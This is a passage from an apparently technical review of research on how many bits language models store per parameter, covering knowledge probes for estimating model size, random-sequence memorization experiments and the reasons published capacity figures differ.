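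Each tenfold increase in model size adds about 16 percentage points to accuracy. The fitted line explains 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910). In mixture-of-experts models, accuracy correlated more closely with the total number of parameters than with the number used for each token, which is consistent with the results from invented biographies.

The line can also be used in reverse, to estimate the size of a model whose maker doesn't disclose it. A score of 72% corresponds to about a trillion parameters. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which in this case means from 0.3 to 3.2 trillion. A difference of one percentage point in the score changes the estimate by about 16%. Li estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, but few open models are large enough to check the line in that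 range.

If the questions test storage, better training methods should not let a small model answer many more of them. Li checked this with 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, scores at a given size on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month. *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a reply by Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan to an earlier version of Li's work, also found no appreciable trend in accuracy on the questions, even after allowing for differences between companies and model families.

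This is the best evidence that the questions measure something different from ordinary benchmarks, but it doesn't prove that storage per parameter stayed constant. The upper end of Li's confidence interval is 0.33 points a month, or 4 points a year, about as much as a model would gain from being 1.8 times as large. A flat trend could also mean that models of a given size continued to be trained on obscure facts about equally often, without reaching their capacity.

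### Counting bits or fitting a line

Li justifies estimating size from knowledge by turning the counting argument for storage around. If a model's stored facts contain F bits and each parameter can hold at most b bits, the number of parameters N must satisfy

N ≥ F / b

The inequality is correct, but the test contains too few bits to make it useful. Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits, since it could be any of roughly 500 years. The answers to all 1,400 questions therefore contain about 12,600 bits, which about 6,300 parameters could hold at the 2 bits per parameter measured with invented facts.

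A useful bound would require knowing how many similar facts the model has stored besides the ones in the test, and nobody knows that number. If each question stood for a million others, F would be 12.6 billion bits and the model would need at least 6.3 billion parameters. If each stood for ten million, it would need at least 63 billion. The 9 bits are uncertain too, because someone who knows that most universities in a country opened after 1950 needs only about 6 bits for the year. The figure of 2 bits per parameter was measured for one kind of training, so another model might store more. A guaranteed bound for 16-bit parameters would have to use b = 16, which would give a minimum of one eighth as many parameters.

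The size estimates therefore come entirely from the fitted line, and much of that line's slope comes from how Li built the tiers. The five open landmarks run from 0.5 billion to a trillion parameters. If every model answered the tiers up to its own size and no others, accuracy would rise by a seventh, or 14 points, at each landmark, which is about 17 points per tenfold increase in size. The slope Li found, 15.9 points, reflects the spacing of the landmarks and can't be read as a rate of storage.

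Most models from other companies fall near the same line, which the design does not guarantee. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the rest, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. He kept the same tiers throughout, so this check doesn't remove the landmarks' influence on the questions.

### Exposure, refusals and recall

Two models of the same size can score differently because one saw the facts more often in training. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall depends on both the size of the model and how frequent the topic is. Li's results show that recall also varies with the kind of fact. For subjects with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, models answered 73% of the questions about names correctly, but only 47% of those about founding years. Texts that mention a famous bridge nearly always name it, but few say when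 it opened. Training on more local histories could therefore raise a model's score, and the size estimate based on it, without adding any parameters.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates a model's size from how well it predicts the next word of widely circulated texts. Most models have probably seen these texts many times, which should reduce differences in exposure. But many of the words are predictable, so this method guards against guessing less well than a test of obscure facts does.

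Refusals can have an even larger effect. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's test, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model declined to answer 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. On the line, the two overall scores correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 50 billion parameters. Li thinks most of the difference is due to refusals and treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds. A single model's refusal rate can also vary by language. According to *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), Llama 3.1 responded that it didn't know for 51.5% of the facts it failed to give in Arabic, but only 5% of those it failed to give in English.

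A model may also try to answer but fail to recall something it has stored. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 points higher on Li's test when it reasoned in writing before answering, which made the estimate of its size 12 times larger even though its weights were the same. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models such as GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* instead attributes the failures of the models it tested to missing knowledge.

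Differences in model size may explain part of this disagreement. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also found that the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the model with 27 billion. Failures of recall made up a growing share of the errors as model size increased. If that holds generally, test scores understate storage most in the largest models.

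### Penalties for wrong answers

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model that guesses has an advantage over one that answers "I don't know." Even on the seventh tier, the median model got about 8% right and the best got 22% to 28%. Li thinks these scores are partly due to lucky or half-informed guesses.

In the April 2026 version of the test, Li deducted a point for each wrong answer and estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. He wrote that a model's score on a tier could fall below zero, but Sturgeon and Chan found that his code raised negative scores to zero. This helped small models, which guess a lot, and flattened the fitted line, so the same lead in accuracy translated into a larger lead in estimated size. When Sturgeon and Chan let scores go negative and removed 131 questions they considered ambiguous or wrong, their estimate for GPT-5.5 was 1.5 trillion, with an interval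 from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They warn against taking that as its true size either.

In his reply, Li listed estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and the set of open models. He conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised version has no penalty, so scores can't go negative. The table shows how two of the revised estimates change if the penalty is restored and negative tier scores are again raised to zero.

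| Points deducted per wrong answer | R² on open models | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.910 | 2.2 trillion | 0.54 trillion |
| 0.25 | 0.936 | 1.6 trillion | 0.76 trillion |
| 0.5 | 0.935 | 1.5 trillion | 0.92 trillion |
| 1 | 0.934 | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| 2 | 0.920 | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

GPT-4.1 seldom refuses to answer, while Claude Opus 4.7 often does. With no penalty, GPT-4.1 appears to be four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7, but with a two-point penalty it appears slightly smaller. The line fits the open models about equally well in every row, so the fit is little reason to prefer one estimate over another.

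## Does random data rule out generalization?

The random-sequence method works only if no training sequence helps a model predict another. Morris and colleagues draw sequences independently to meet this condition. Researchers can also test it by scoring random sequences held out of training. Tan and colleagues did this and found almost no memorized bits in the held-out sequences.

A model can still learn which tokens occur, as Tan and colleagues' adapters partly did. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) took pretrained models and trained them repeatedly on a single random string of 1,024 letters. During the first eight or so passes, Pythia-1B's accuracy rose to the level of random guessing among the letters in the string and stopped there. The model began to learn which letter came where only after that. As with the adapters, measuring against the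 true entropy does not count what the model gains by learning the alphabet.

### Learning to store faster

A model can also learn from random data how to store it, which is more useful. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) generated 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each and trained transformers to predict each bit from the previous ones. Some models had 12 layers, like the smallest GPT-2, and others had a single attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP.

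The sequences' frequencies followed Zipf's law, a pattern also common in natural data. The probability of drawing the kth most common sequence was proportional to 1/k. With 256 sequences per training step, the most common one appeared about 21 times per step and the rarest about once every 4,700 steps.

Nguyen and colleagues counted a sequence as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because even a model that had stored all 100,000 sequences would score only about 92% on a rare one. It takes the first 17 or so bits to identify such a sequence, so the model would have to guess them and would get about half wrong.

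Rare sequences needed fewer exposures than common ones. In the 12-layer models, the number of exposures needed fell roughly as k^−0.7, so a sequence 100 times as rare needed about one twenty-fifth as many. In the one-layer models it fell as k^−0.85, or to about one fiftieth as many for the same difference in rarity. Both power laws applied only up to some maximum rank, which was higher in larger models. Since the rare sequences reached the threshold later in training, the models seemed to store more per exposure as training went on.

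To estimate how fast this improvement was, the researchers treated a sequence of N bits as memorized once its exposures had written N bits into the model:

p_k × [r(1) + r(2) + … + r(τ_k)] ≈ N

Here p_k is the probability of drawing the sequence, τ_k is the step at which the model has memorized it, and r(t) is the rate of storage at step t. If r(t) grows as t^β and the number of exposures needed falls as k^−α, then under Zipf's law β = α/(1 − α). This puts β at about 2.3 for the 12-layer models and 5.7 for the one-layer models, so doubling the training time would multiply the rate by about 5 and 50, respectively. The estimate is rough because a small error in α changes β greatly when α is close to 1.

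Comparing common sequences with rare ones can also mislead. Common sequences appear many times at the very start of training, when the model can barely store anything, and this alone would make rare ones look easier to learn.

So Nguyen and colleagues ran a more direct test. After 40,000 steps, they replaced all the training sequences with a fresh random set. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, which confirms that the old sequences did not help the model predict the new ones. But accuracy recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training, for both common and rare sequences. At the same rank, a new sequence needed fewer exposures than an old one had. The largest one-layer models, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new sequences from a single exposure. Nguyen and colleagues call this effect meta-memorization.

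Speicher and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained Pythia-1B on one random string after another. The model needed 29 passes to reach 99% accuracy on the first string, but only 8 on a new string after memorizing 15 others. The speedup came after the model had learned the strings' alphabet, so learning the alphabet faster doesn't explain it. The model also forgot old strings as it learned new ones, though more slowly as training went on.

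Part of such a speed-up may come from the size of the network's weights. Training tends to enlarge them, which can change how quickly the network learns its next task. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin et al., 2020) controlled for this in image classifiers by training a network on 20,000 images with random labels, scaling its weights back to their original size, and then training it on 25,000 other images with new random labels. In some settings the network still learned the new labels faster than an untrained one, but in others, with a different initial weight scale and number of labels, the earlier training slowed it down.

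Only the labels were random in that experiment, so the networks could learn what the images had in common. Nguyen and colleagues' sequences contain no such structure, which makes their result more surprising. But they do not report a version of the switch with rescaled weights, so the size of the weights may explain some of the speed-up.

### What carries over to new sequences

Nguyen and colleagues used the one-layer models to find out which part of the network had improved. They propose that the attention layer learns a general way to convey which sequence the model is processing, while the feed-forward part (the MLP) stores the sequences' contents.

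One piece of evidence comes from combining weights from two points in training. After a second period of training, on new sequences, a model predicted those sequences well but had forgotten the original ones. The researchers then restored the MLP weights from just before the second period and kept the final attention weights. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the original sequences better than chance. Much of the information about the original sequences must therefore have been in the old MLP weights, and the attention weights could still use at least part of it after training on other data.

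They also tested how well the attention layer and the MLP each distinguish between sequences that the model has never trained on. Every 1,000 steps, they showed the model 1,000 new sequences and recorded both parts' outputs at 25 positions in each sequence. They then trained linear classifiers to identify the sequence from these outputs. With attention outputs, the classifiers soon exceeded 80% accuracy and kept improving. With MLP outputs, accuracy levelled off well below 50% and later declined, presumably because the MLP's task is to predict the next bit, which doesn't require preserving the sequence's identity.

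The attention heads suggest how this works. Many had learned to attend to fixed positions, regardless of which bit the model was predicting. The MLP therefore received much the same information about a sequence at bit 60 as at bit 90, and could use one stored record for both.

To test whether better attention makes storage easier, the researchers copied the model every 50 steps, froze the copy's attention weights, and trained only its MLP on unseen sequences. Later copies learned these sequences better, especially in large models, and success rose with the accuracy of the classifiers on attention outputs. This is weaker evidence than the swap, because the copies also inherited a trained MLP, which may explain part of the improvement. Attaching a new MLP to the frozen attention layer would separate the effect of attention from that of the MLP. In another test, models with all attention weights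 set to zero failed to learn the sequences, as expected, because a transformer can't combine information from earlier bits without attention.

The researchers also built a simplified mathematical model of the proposed mechanism. It keeps a list of stored sequences and represents each one, μ, by a short key φ_μ. A small number of attention heads compress the visible bits of the current sequence into a query q. The probability of retrieving stored sequence μ is

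π_μ = exp(η q·φ_μ) / (the sum of the same expression over all stored sequences)

where η controls how strongly the model favours the best match. To predict the next bit, it adds up the probabilities of all stored sequences that have a 1 in that position. In one version, the researchers trained the compression to retrieve the right sequence, then froze it and replaced the dataset. Accuracy on the new sequences was comparable to accuracy on the old ones. A fixed way of reading can therefore serve one random dataset after another. With more heads the query can carry more information, which would explain why larger models learn faster. But the simplified model has a separate memory by design, so it can't show that transformers divide the work in this way.

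Transformers don't have to divide the work so neatly between attention and MLPs. Tan and colleagues' adapters stored about 2 bits per parameter in attention matrices alone, and Allen-Zhu and Li's GPT-2 could store invented facts without any MLPs. The division in the models Nguyen and colleagues tested seems to have resulted from training, and other designs may produce a different one.

### The number of bits and the speed of storage

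These results don't invalidate the count of stored bits. A model that has learned an efficient way to store 100-bit sequences still needs about 100 bits to record a new one, because nothing it has learned helps predict the new one. Its codelength for a sequence falls below about 100 bits only after it has trained on that sequence. The skill may occupy some of the parameters, leaving fewer for the sequences, but this would make the count an underestimate.

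A model's learning speed depends on its earlier training. Two models with equal capacity may need very different numbers of exposures to store the same string if one has already memorized thousands like it. Speicher and colleagues found that pretrained models memorized random strings faster than untrained ones, but in Tan and colleagues' experiments pretraining did not increase the amount that adapters could store. Faster memorization therefore need not mean greater capacity.

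Memorization speed doesn't even follow the number of bits. A random string of 1,024 letters contains 1,024 bits if its alphabet has two letters and about 4,800 if its alphabet has 26. Pythia-1B memorized the strings with the 26-letter alphabet first, and had not finished memorizing the two-letter ones after 100 passes.

Learning speed affects capacity estimates whenever training stops early or gives some sequences few exposures. Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of sequences a model memorized grew in proportion to its parameters, at about 5 sequences per thousand parameters in the one-layer models and 10 in the 12-layer models. At 100 bits per sequence, that is a capacity of 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, far below Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6.

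The 12-layer models were trained on each of the rarest sequences only about 40 times, and their loss was still falling slowly when training ended. A sequence just above the 90% threshold counts as 100 bits even though some of its bits are wrong, and one just below it counts as zero. Nguyen and colleagues note that their estimates may depend on this threshold, the length of the sequences and the training settings. Their figure supports the claim that storage grows in proportion to model size better than it measures how much a parameter can hold.

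### Random numbers from a short program

"Random" training data usually come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short starting number, the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone with the program and the seed can reproduce the whole dataset. Four million sequences of 704 bits contain 2.8 billion bits by the usual count. But if they come from a known generator with a 128-bit seed, there are at most 2^128 possible datasets, so the Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits.

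Morris and colleagues' formal definition of memorization has the same problem. It measures the information in a text by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the text. A very short program can output a pseudorandom dataset, so taken literally, the definition implies that even a model that reproduces the whole dataset has memorized almost nothing. In practice, Morris and colleagues estimate information content from the model's probabilities, which avoids the problem as long as the model hasn't learned the generator. If it had, it could predict any number of sequences, seen or unseen, and its storage score would grow without limit.

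Transformers can learn to predict the output of simple pseudo-random number generators. A linear congruential generator, for example, multiplies the last number by a constant a, adds a constant c, and keeps the remainder after division by m. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) shows that, for a fixed m of up to 2^32, a transformer can learn to predict such sequences from context even when it has never seen their a and c.

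Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, tested a harder family, permuted congruential generators, which scramble the result and output only part of it. With m = 2^16, a model trained on one variant predicted new sequences almost perfectly after seeing 128 numbers. In a related test on linear generators that output only one bit of each number, a model's accuracy reached 95% by the 256th bit, compared with 50% for guessing.

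But the difficulty grows quickly with m. The models needed about ½√m numbers of context to reach 90% accuracy, or 1,024 numbers at m = 2^22, the largest value tested. For m of 2^20 and above, training failed within the allotted steps unless it began with smaller generators. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used software library, belongs to this family and has m = 2^128. If the same rule held at that size, a model would need about 9 × 10^18 numbers of context, while Morris and colleagues' sequences were 64 tokens long. The comparison is rough because the constants changed with every sequence in Tao and Barkeshli's experiments. A capacity experiment may draw its whole dataset from one generator with fixed constants, which could be easier to learn.

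A network may also be able to run a generator without being able to discover it. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (Li and Zeng, 2025) proves that a 17-layer transformer that writes out intermediate steps can simulate the Mersenne Twister, another common generator. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. In the paper's experiment, a GPT-2 model reached nearly perfect accuracy on its training numbers, but it could have stored them without learning the generator, just as a model that gives the correct value of 2^100 could have memorized it without doing the calculation.

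### Random to a limited learner

The random-sequence method therefore needs a notion of randomness that takes the learner's abilities into account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) provide one in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is encrypted messages from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to everyone else.

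Their definition starts with a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use. H_V(Y) is the lowest average codelength for Y that any predictor in V can achieve, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest it can achieve when it is also given X. The usable information that X provides about Y is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, as when someone decrypts a message. The random-sequence method needs training sequences that provide no usable information about one another, even if they aren't independent in Shannon's sense.

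*From Entropy to Epiplexity* shows that a good enough generator meets this need. Among all programs that run within a time limit, the paper uses the one that minimizes the sum of the program's length and the average codelength of the data under it. The program's length is the data's epiplexity, or learnable structure, and the average codelength is the data's time-bounded entropy.

A cryptographically secure generator is one whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness, except with a negligible advantage ε. If such a generator stretches a seed of k bits into n bits, the time-bounded entropy H_T and the epiplexity S_T of its output satisfy

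n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + nε

where c is a small constant. A million bits from a 256-bit seed thus have a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits, but a time-bounded entropy of almost exactly a million, with hardly any structure to learn. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also doesn't cover NumPy's default, which was never meant to be secure, so for that generator the case rests on experiments.

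A capacity study trains a particular network with a particular procedure, so its learner is more limited than these theorems require. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* notes that one could restrict the predictors to those a given procedure can reach. A transformer with the right seed built into its weights would predict the whole dataset, but gradient descent would have to find that seed first.

### Checks for a careful study

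Held-out sequences are the most informative check on the bit count. They should come from the same generator run as the training data, because a model could learn constants specific to that run. If their codelength stays at the true entropy, the model has learned nothing that helps it predict unseen content. A second check is to enlarge the dataset, since storage levels off when a model is full but would keep rising if the model had learned the generator. Repeating one training run with a cryptographically secure generator or a physical source of noise would take little extra work and rule out a weakness in the original software generator.

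Claims about how fast a model memorizes need different controls. Researchers can compare a trained model with an untrained one on the same fresh sequences, after rescaling the trained weights and clearing the optimizer's record of past updates. They can also change the length or alphabet of the sequences to test how far the skill transfers. In studies that plant secrets, a model that has already seen hundreds of random codes in the same format may memorize the next one faster than it would memorize the only such code in an ordinary dataset. Researchers could measure this effect by planting different numbers of codes in otherwise identical runs.

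## Why published figures differ

Published estimates of capacity run from under 1 to about 5 bits per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, report one of the lowest, 0.785, for very small transformers that they trained on random labels. The main estimates compare as follows:

| Study | Data | What counts as stored | Training length | Parameters counted | Bits per parameter |
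|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | Random inputs with yes-or-no labels | Information about the labels | Settings tuned over hundreds to thousands of runs | The recurrent network's | 3 to 6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Bits saved on names and attributes | 1,000 exposures (100) | All but the rows for unused tokens | About 2 (about 1) |
| Morris and colleagues | Random 64-token sequences | Bits saved on every token | 1 million steps | All | About 3.6 |
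| Tan and colleagues | Random 64-token sequences | Bits saved on every token | 256,000 steps | The adapter's | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random 100-bit sequences, some much rarer than others | 100 bits for each sequence predicted with 90% accuracy | 80,000 or 200,000 steps | All | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random four-token inputs with random labels | Bits saved on the labels | Up to 5,000 passes | All | 0.785 |
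| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Facts in a dataset that the model recalls without error | Up to 40,000 passes | All | About 2.2 for the largest datasets |

The studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing two of their figures can't isolate a cause. Experiments that changed only one condition show directly that training length and tuning affect the result. The effect of the choice of parameters can be calculated, but the effects of strict scoring and of counting only labels have to be inferred.

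### Training length and settings

Short training lowers the measured capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li measured half as much storage after 100 exposures as after 1,000, and Tan and colleagues measured 14% to 34% less after 16,000 steps than after 256,000. Song and Ye found that the number of passes a model needs to memorize random labels grows exponentially with the share of its capacity that the labels fill. By their formula, a model needs about 37 passes when the labels fill a tenth of its capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. A limit on training time therefore matters most when a model is nearly full, which is when researchers measure its capacity.

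Basareh and colleagues object that Morris and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, so each sequence had fewer exposures in a larger dataset. This did reduce the amount stored from the very largest datasets. But about 36,000 sequences were enough to fill the 6.86-million-parameter model, and in a dataset of that size each sequence had about 57,000 exposures. A lack of exposures therefore probably didn't lower the estimate of 3.6 by much.

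The low figure reported by Nguyen and colleagues is more likely due to too few exposures than to unequal frequencies. Their 12-layer models saw the rarest sequences only about 40 times. Unequal frequencies alone don't seem to reduce capacity. Basareh and colleagues also trained models on facts whose frequencies followed Zipf's law, but they included even the rarest fact in every training step and got results similar to those for equally frequent facts. Tuning may also have lowered Nguyen and colleagues' figure, since they used one learning rate for every model and their largest models failed to converge.

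Song and Ye trained their models with dropout and strong weight decay, which both discourage memorization. Dropout sets some of the network's internal values to zero at random during training. Their weight decay shrank every parameter by 0.1% at each step, enough to halve it in about 700 steps unless training keeps renewing it. Allen-Zhu and Li used weight decay at most a fiftieth as strong, and Tan and colleagues used none for their adapters. Dropout and weight decay probably explain part of the 0.785 figure, but Song and Ye did not measure capacity without them. They needed a scale for comparing models trained in the same way, and they say their figure is not an upper limit for the design. They also measured capacity only in models with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters.

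A model's starting point can also lower the measured figure, as short training can. Within 16,000 steps, rank-1 adapters stored 2.22 bits per parameter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but only 0.73 to 1.32 on three Pythia models. Before training, the smallest Pythia model needed 1,958 bits to encode a 704-bit random sequence, compared with 1,068 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. An adapter on that Pythia model therefore had to correct much more before Tan and colleagues could count any storage. They did not train these adapters for longer, so the low figures may reflect slow learning rather than limited capacity.

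### Labels or whole sequences

In Song and Ye's test, each example consists of four random tokens and one of 115 labels. Only the label counts, so an example adds at most 6.8 bits to the score. To label the examples correctly, the model must also tell thousands of random inputs apart, but the parameters it uses for this add nothing to the score by themselves. In the random-sequence test, the model is also scored on predicting nearly every token that helps to identify a sequence. A 64-token sequence also trains the model on 64 predictions at a time, while a labeled example trains it on one.

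This might explain why tests that count only labels give lower figures for transformers. Basareh and colleagues also counted only the last token of each fact and found about 2.2 bits per parameter, while Morris and colleagues found 3.6. But Collins and colleagues measured about 5 bits per parameter in recurrent networks using one-bit labels, so counting only labels doesn't always produce a low figure.

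None of these studies trained the same network both to predict every token of a sequence and to predict only the last. A direct test would train one copy of a transformer on each task, with enough random sequences to reach each copy's storage limit.

### Exact recall or partial credit

Scoring by codelength gives credit for partial knowledge of a sequence, while a threshold counts the whole sequence or none of it. Under the formula that Collins and colleagues used, a model that predicts a 100-bit sequence with 90% accuracy has stored about 53 bits of it if its errors fall at random, and a model with 89% accuracy has stored about 50. Nguyen and colleagues used a threshold that counts 100 bits in the first case and none in the second, so their total can be too high or too low. They did not try other thresholds.

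Requiring nearly complete recall lowers the capacity figure by roughly 10% to 20% in both the adapter and the biography experiments. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with about 550,000 parameters, stored 98% of the bits in 800 random sequences (1.0 bits per parameter), 93% in 1,600 (1.9) and 54% in 3,200 (2.2). If Tan and colleagues had counted only datasets of which the adapter stored at least 90%, they would have reported 1.9 instead of 2.2. In the biography experiments, models learned a dataset almost perfectly if it contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, but the most they stored was 2.0 to 2.3.

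A per-sequence threshold can understate storage by more if the dataset is too large for the model. Morris and colleagues report that an overfilled model divides its storage about equally among its training examples. If the adapter did the same with the 3,200 sequences, it stored about half of each. A count of sequences that were at least 90% stored would then be zero, even though the adapter held more bits than it did with 1,600 sequences.

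Strict scoring doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between facts and random sequences. Raising Basareh and colleagues' 2.2 bits per parameter by a fifth gives about 2.6, still well below 3.6. Training length probably doesn't explain the gap either, because they allowed up to 40,000 exposures and tuned the training settings thoroughly. Counting only the labels may be a cause, as may other differences between the two tasks.

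### Which parameters count

A language model has a token table, which holds one row of trainable numbers for each token in its vocabulary. In small models, the table can make up most of the parameters. The smallest model that Morris and colleagues tested had about 80,400 parameters, of which 65,536 were in the table (32 for each of 2,048 tokens). Trained with 16-bit numbers, it stored about 316,000 bits, or 3.93 per parameter. Dividing the same amount by only the 14,800 or so parameters outside the table would give 21 bits per parameter, but a 16-bit number can hold at most 16. The token table must therefore have held some of the information.

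Even when researchers count every parameter they train, the result depends on where those parameters are. Tan and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, which trains a set of vectors placed in front of the input and leaves the model unchanged. In a single run, 190 vectors with about 36,000 parameters stored 0.19 bits per parameter. A LoRA adapter of about the same size, applied to all matrices, stored 2.99 bits per parameter.

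### Does storage grow in proportion to size?

Most of these studies found that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In October 2026, Basareh and colleagues reported a seemingly much more favourable law, in which the number of random facts a transformer can memorize grows exponentially with its width (the number of values it uses to represent each token).

Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Paris, capital of, France), and every entity and relation is a single token. The model reads the subject and relation and must assign the object the highest probability as the next token. The main experiments used three relations, so n entities gave N = 3n facts. The researchers drew each object at random from the n entities, so each object contains log₂ n bits of information.

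For each of 11 dataset sizes, one study looked for the smallest width at which a one-layer model similar to GPT-2 could recall every fact. The search started at a width of 32, halved it until training failed, and then tried widths between the last success and the first failure. A run succeeded if the model reached 100% accuracy within 40,000 steps after a short warm-up and kept it for 50 consecutive steps. Every step used the whole dataset because random batches had sometimes caused sudden jumps in the loss that took many steps to undo. An automatic search repeated this procedure with 60 combinations of training settings for each of two learning-rate schedules, using three random seeds.

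The smallest sufficient width, d, rose from an average of 3.3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. The best fit was

d = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

By this formula, doubling a large dataset adds only about 1.9 to the width. The researchers tested this and other curves by checking whether each missed the average widths by more than the variation between seeds could explain. The logarithmic curve passed (p = 0.67), and a power law, d = 1.38 × N^0.259, failed (p = 0.00003). For the largest dataset, the power law predicts a width of nearly 23 instead of 19.

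The power law failed only when the researchers included datasets of 12,480 facts. With data up to 6,240 facts, both the power law and the logarithmic curve passed. The researchers also tested a newer design, OLMo-3, but only up to 6,240 facts, and both curves passed there too. A second search, which fixed the width and looked for the largest dataset the model could memorize, again favoured the logarithmic curve.

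The layers of a one-layer model have 12d² + 15d parameters. If d grows with log N, this count grows with (log N)², much more slowly than N. The claim that transformers do better than the linear law is based on this count, which leaves out the token table, where every new entity adds a row.

The largest case had 16,640 entities and 49,920 facts of about 14 bits each, or about 700,000 bits in total. Dividing that by the 4,617 parameters in the layers gives about 152 bits per parameter. But even at 32 bits each, those parameters could hold no more than 148,000 bits, so most of the information must have been in the token table, which had 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, or about 316,000 parameters. Counting all the parameters gives about 2.2 bits per parameter.

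A single entity gives nearly the same figure. It is the subject of three facts, which take 42 bits, and it has its own row of 19 numbers, which works out to 2.2 bits per number. With more entities, each object takes more bits to specify, so the number of bits per entity grows with log N, and the rows must widen at the same rate. The linear law therefore predicts logarithmic growth in width when every entity has its own row.

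Basareh and colleagues also calculated storage per parameter with the token table included. This figure rose from 0.72 bits for the smallest dataset to 1.80 for 780 facts, then stayed between 2.04 and 2.19 for the six largest. These results fit curves that level off, not curves that keep rising. Their headline result is compatible with the linear law because the two use different parameter counts. Lu and colleagues also left out the token table and still found linear growth, but their models spelled out company names with tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Adding companies therefore did not add rows to the table, and the layers had to store most of the new facts.

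### Moving facts out of the token table

Another of the group's experiments kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities and relations. With fewer entities, the token table had fewer rows, and the model needed a greater width. The last three columns of this table are calculated from the widths that Basareh and colleagues report:

| Entities | Relations | Smallest width | Parameters in the layers | Parameters in the token table | Bits per parameter, all counted |
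|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6 | 522 | 55,302 | 2.2 |
| 3,072 | 3 | 15.3 | 3,050 | 47,140 | 2.1 |
| 576 | 16 | 38 | 17,898 | 22,496 | 2.1 |
| 96 | 96 | 45 | 24,975 | 8,640 | 1.8 |

The number of facts was the same throughout. The layers in the last row have 48 times as many parameters as those in the first, but total storage per parameter changed much less. The model seems to have stored facts wherever it had parameters.

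The results for deeper models fit the same explanation. At a width of 8, going from 1 layer to 16 raised the largest dataset a model could memorize from 730 facts to 4,850. That is less than a sevenfold increase, so Basareh and colleagues conclude that capacity grows more slowly than the number of layers. With the token table included, however, models stored about 2.0 bits per parameter with 1 layer, 2.4 with 4 and 1.9 with 16. The deeper models also used much more of the allowed training time before they succeeded, so longer training might have raised their capacity.

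The researchers note that they have not tested whether width still grows logarithmically when the token table has a fixed size. The counting argument for storage implies that logarithmic growth can't continue indefinitely. Once the table is full, further facts have to go into the layers. The layers' parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width, so the width would have to grow at least in proportion to the square root of N.

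### What better tuning changes

Basareh and colleagues attribute the difference between their law and earlier ones to insufficient training and tuning in the earlier studies. To test this, they repeated the search but tuned only the learning rate and batch size, which they say is as much as earlier studies did. The smallest sufficient width then grew roughly as N^0.75, so the parameters in the layers grew roughly as N^1.5, faster than the number of facts. Logarithmic growth appeared only when they also tuned weight decay and how the learning rate falls during training.

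The experiment shows that poor tuning can change both how much a model stores and how storage appears to scale with parameter count. But it doesn't show that better tuning would overturn the linear law. With all parameters counted, the fully tuned models stored about as much per parameter as those of Allen-Zhu and Li. The requirement of perfect recall may hide part of any improvement from tuning.

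Tuning also determined whether the models could use structure in the data. The researchers built one dataset with symmetric relations (if a is a sibling of b, then b is a sibling of a), so half of its facts follow from the other half. In another dataset, the third relation combined the first two, as when the mother of someone's parent is that person's grandmother, so a third of the facts follow from the rest.

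With full tuning, models needed less width for both structured datasets than for random facts at every dataset size of 360 facts or more. With limited tuning, they needed the same width for all three kinds of data. A poorly tuned model may therefore store facts separately even if it could infer some of them from others. This may be why Lu and colleagues' models seemed to store reversed facts twice, although those experiments used real company data and differed in other ways.

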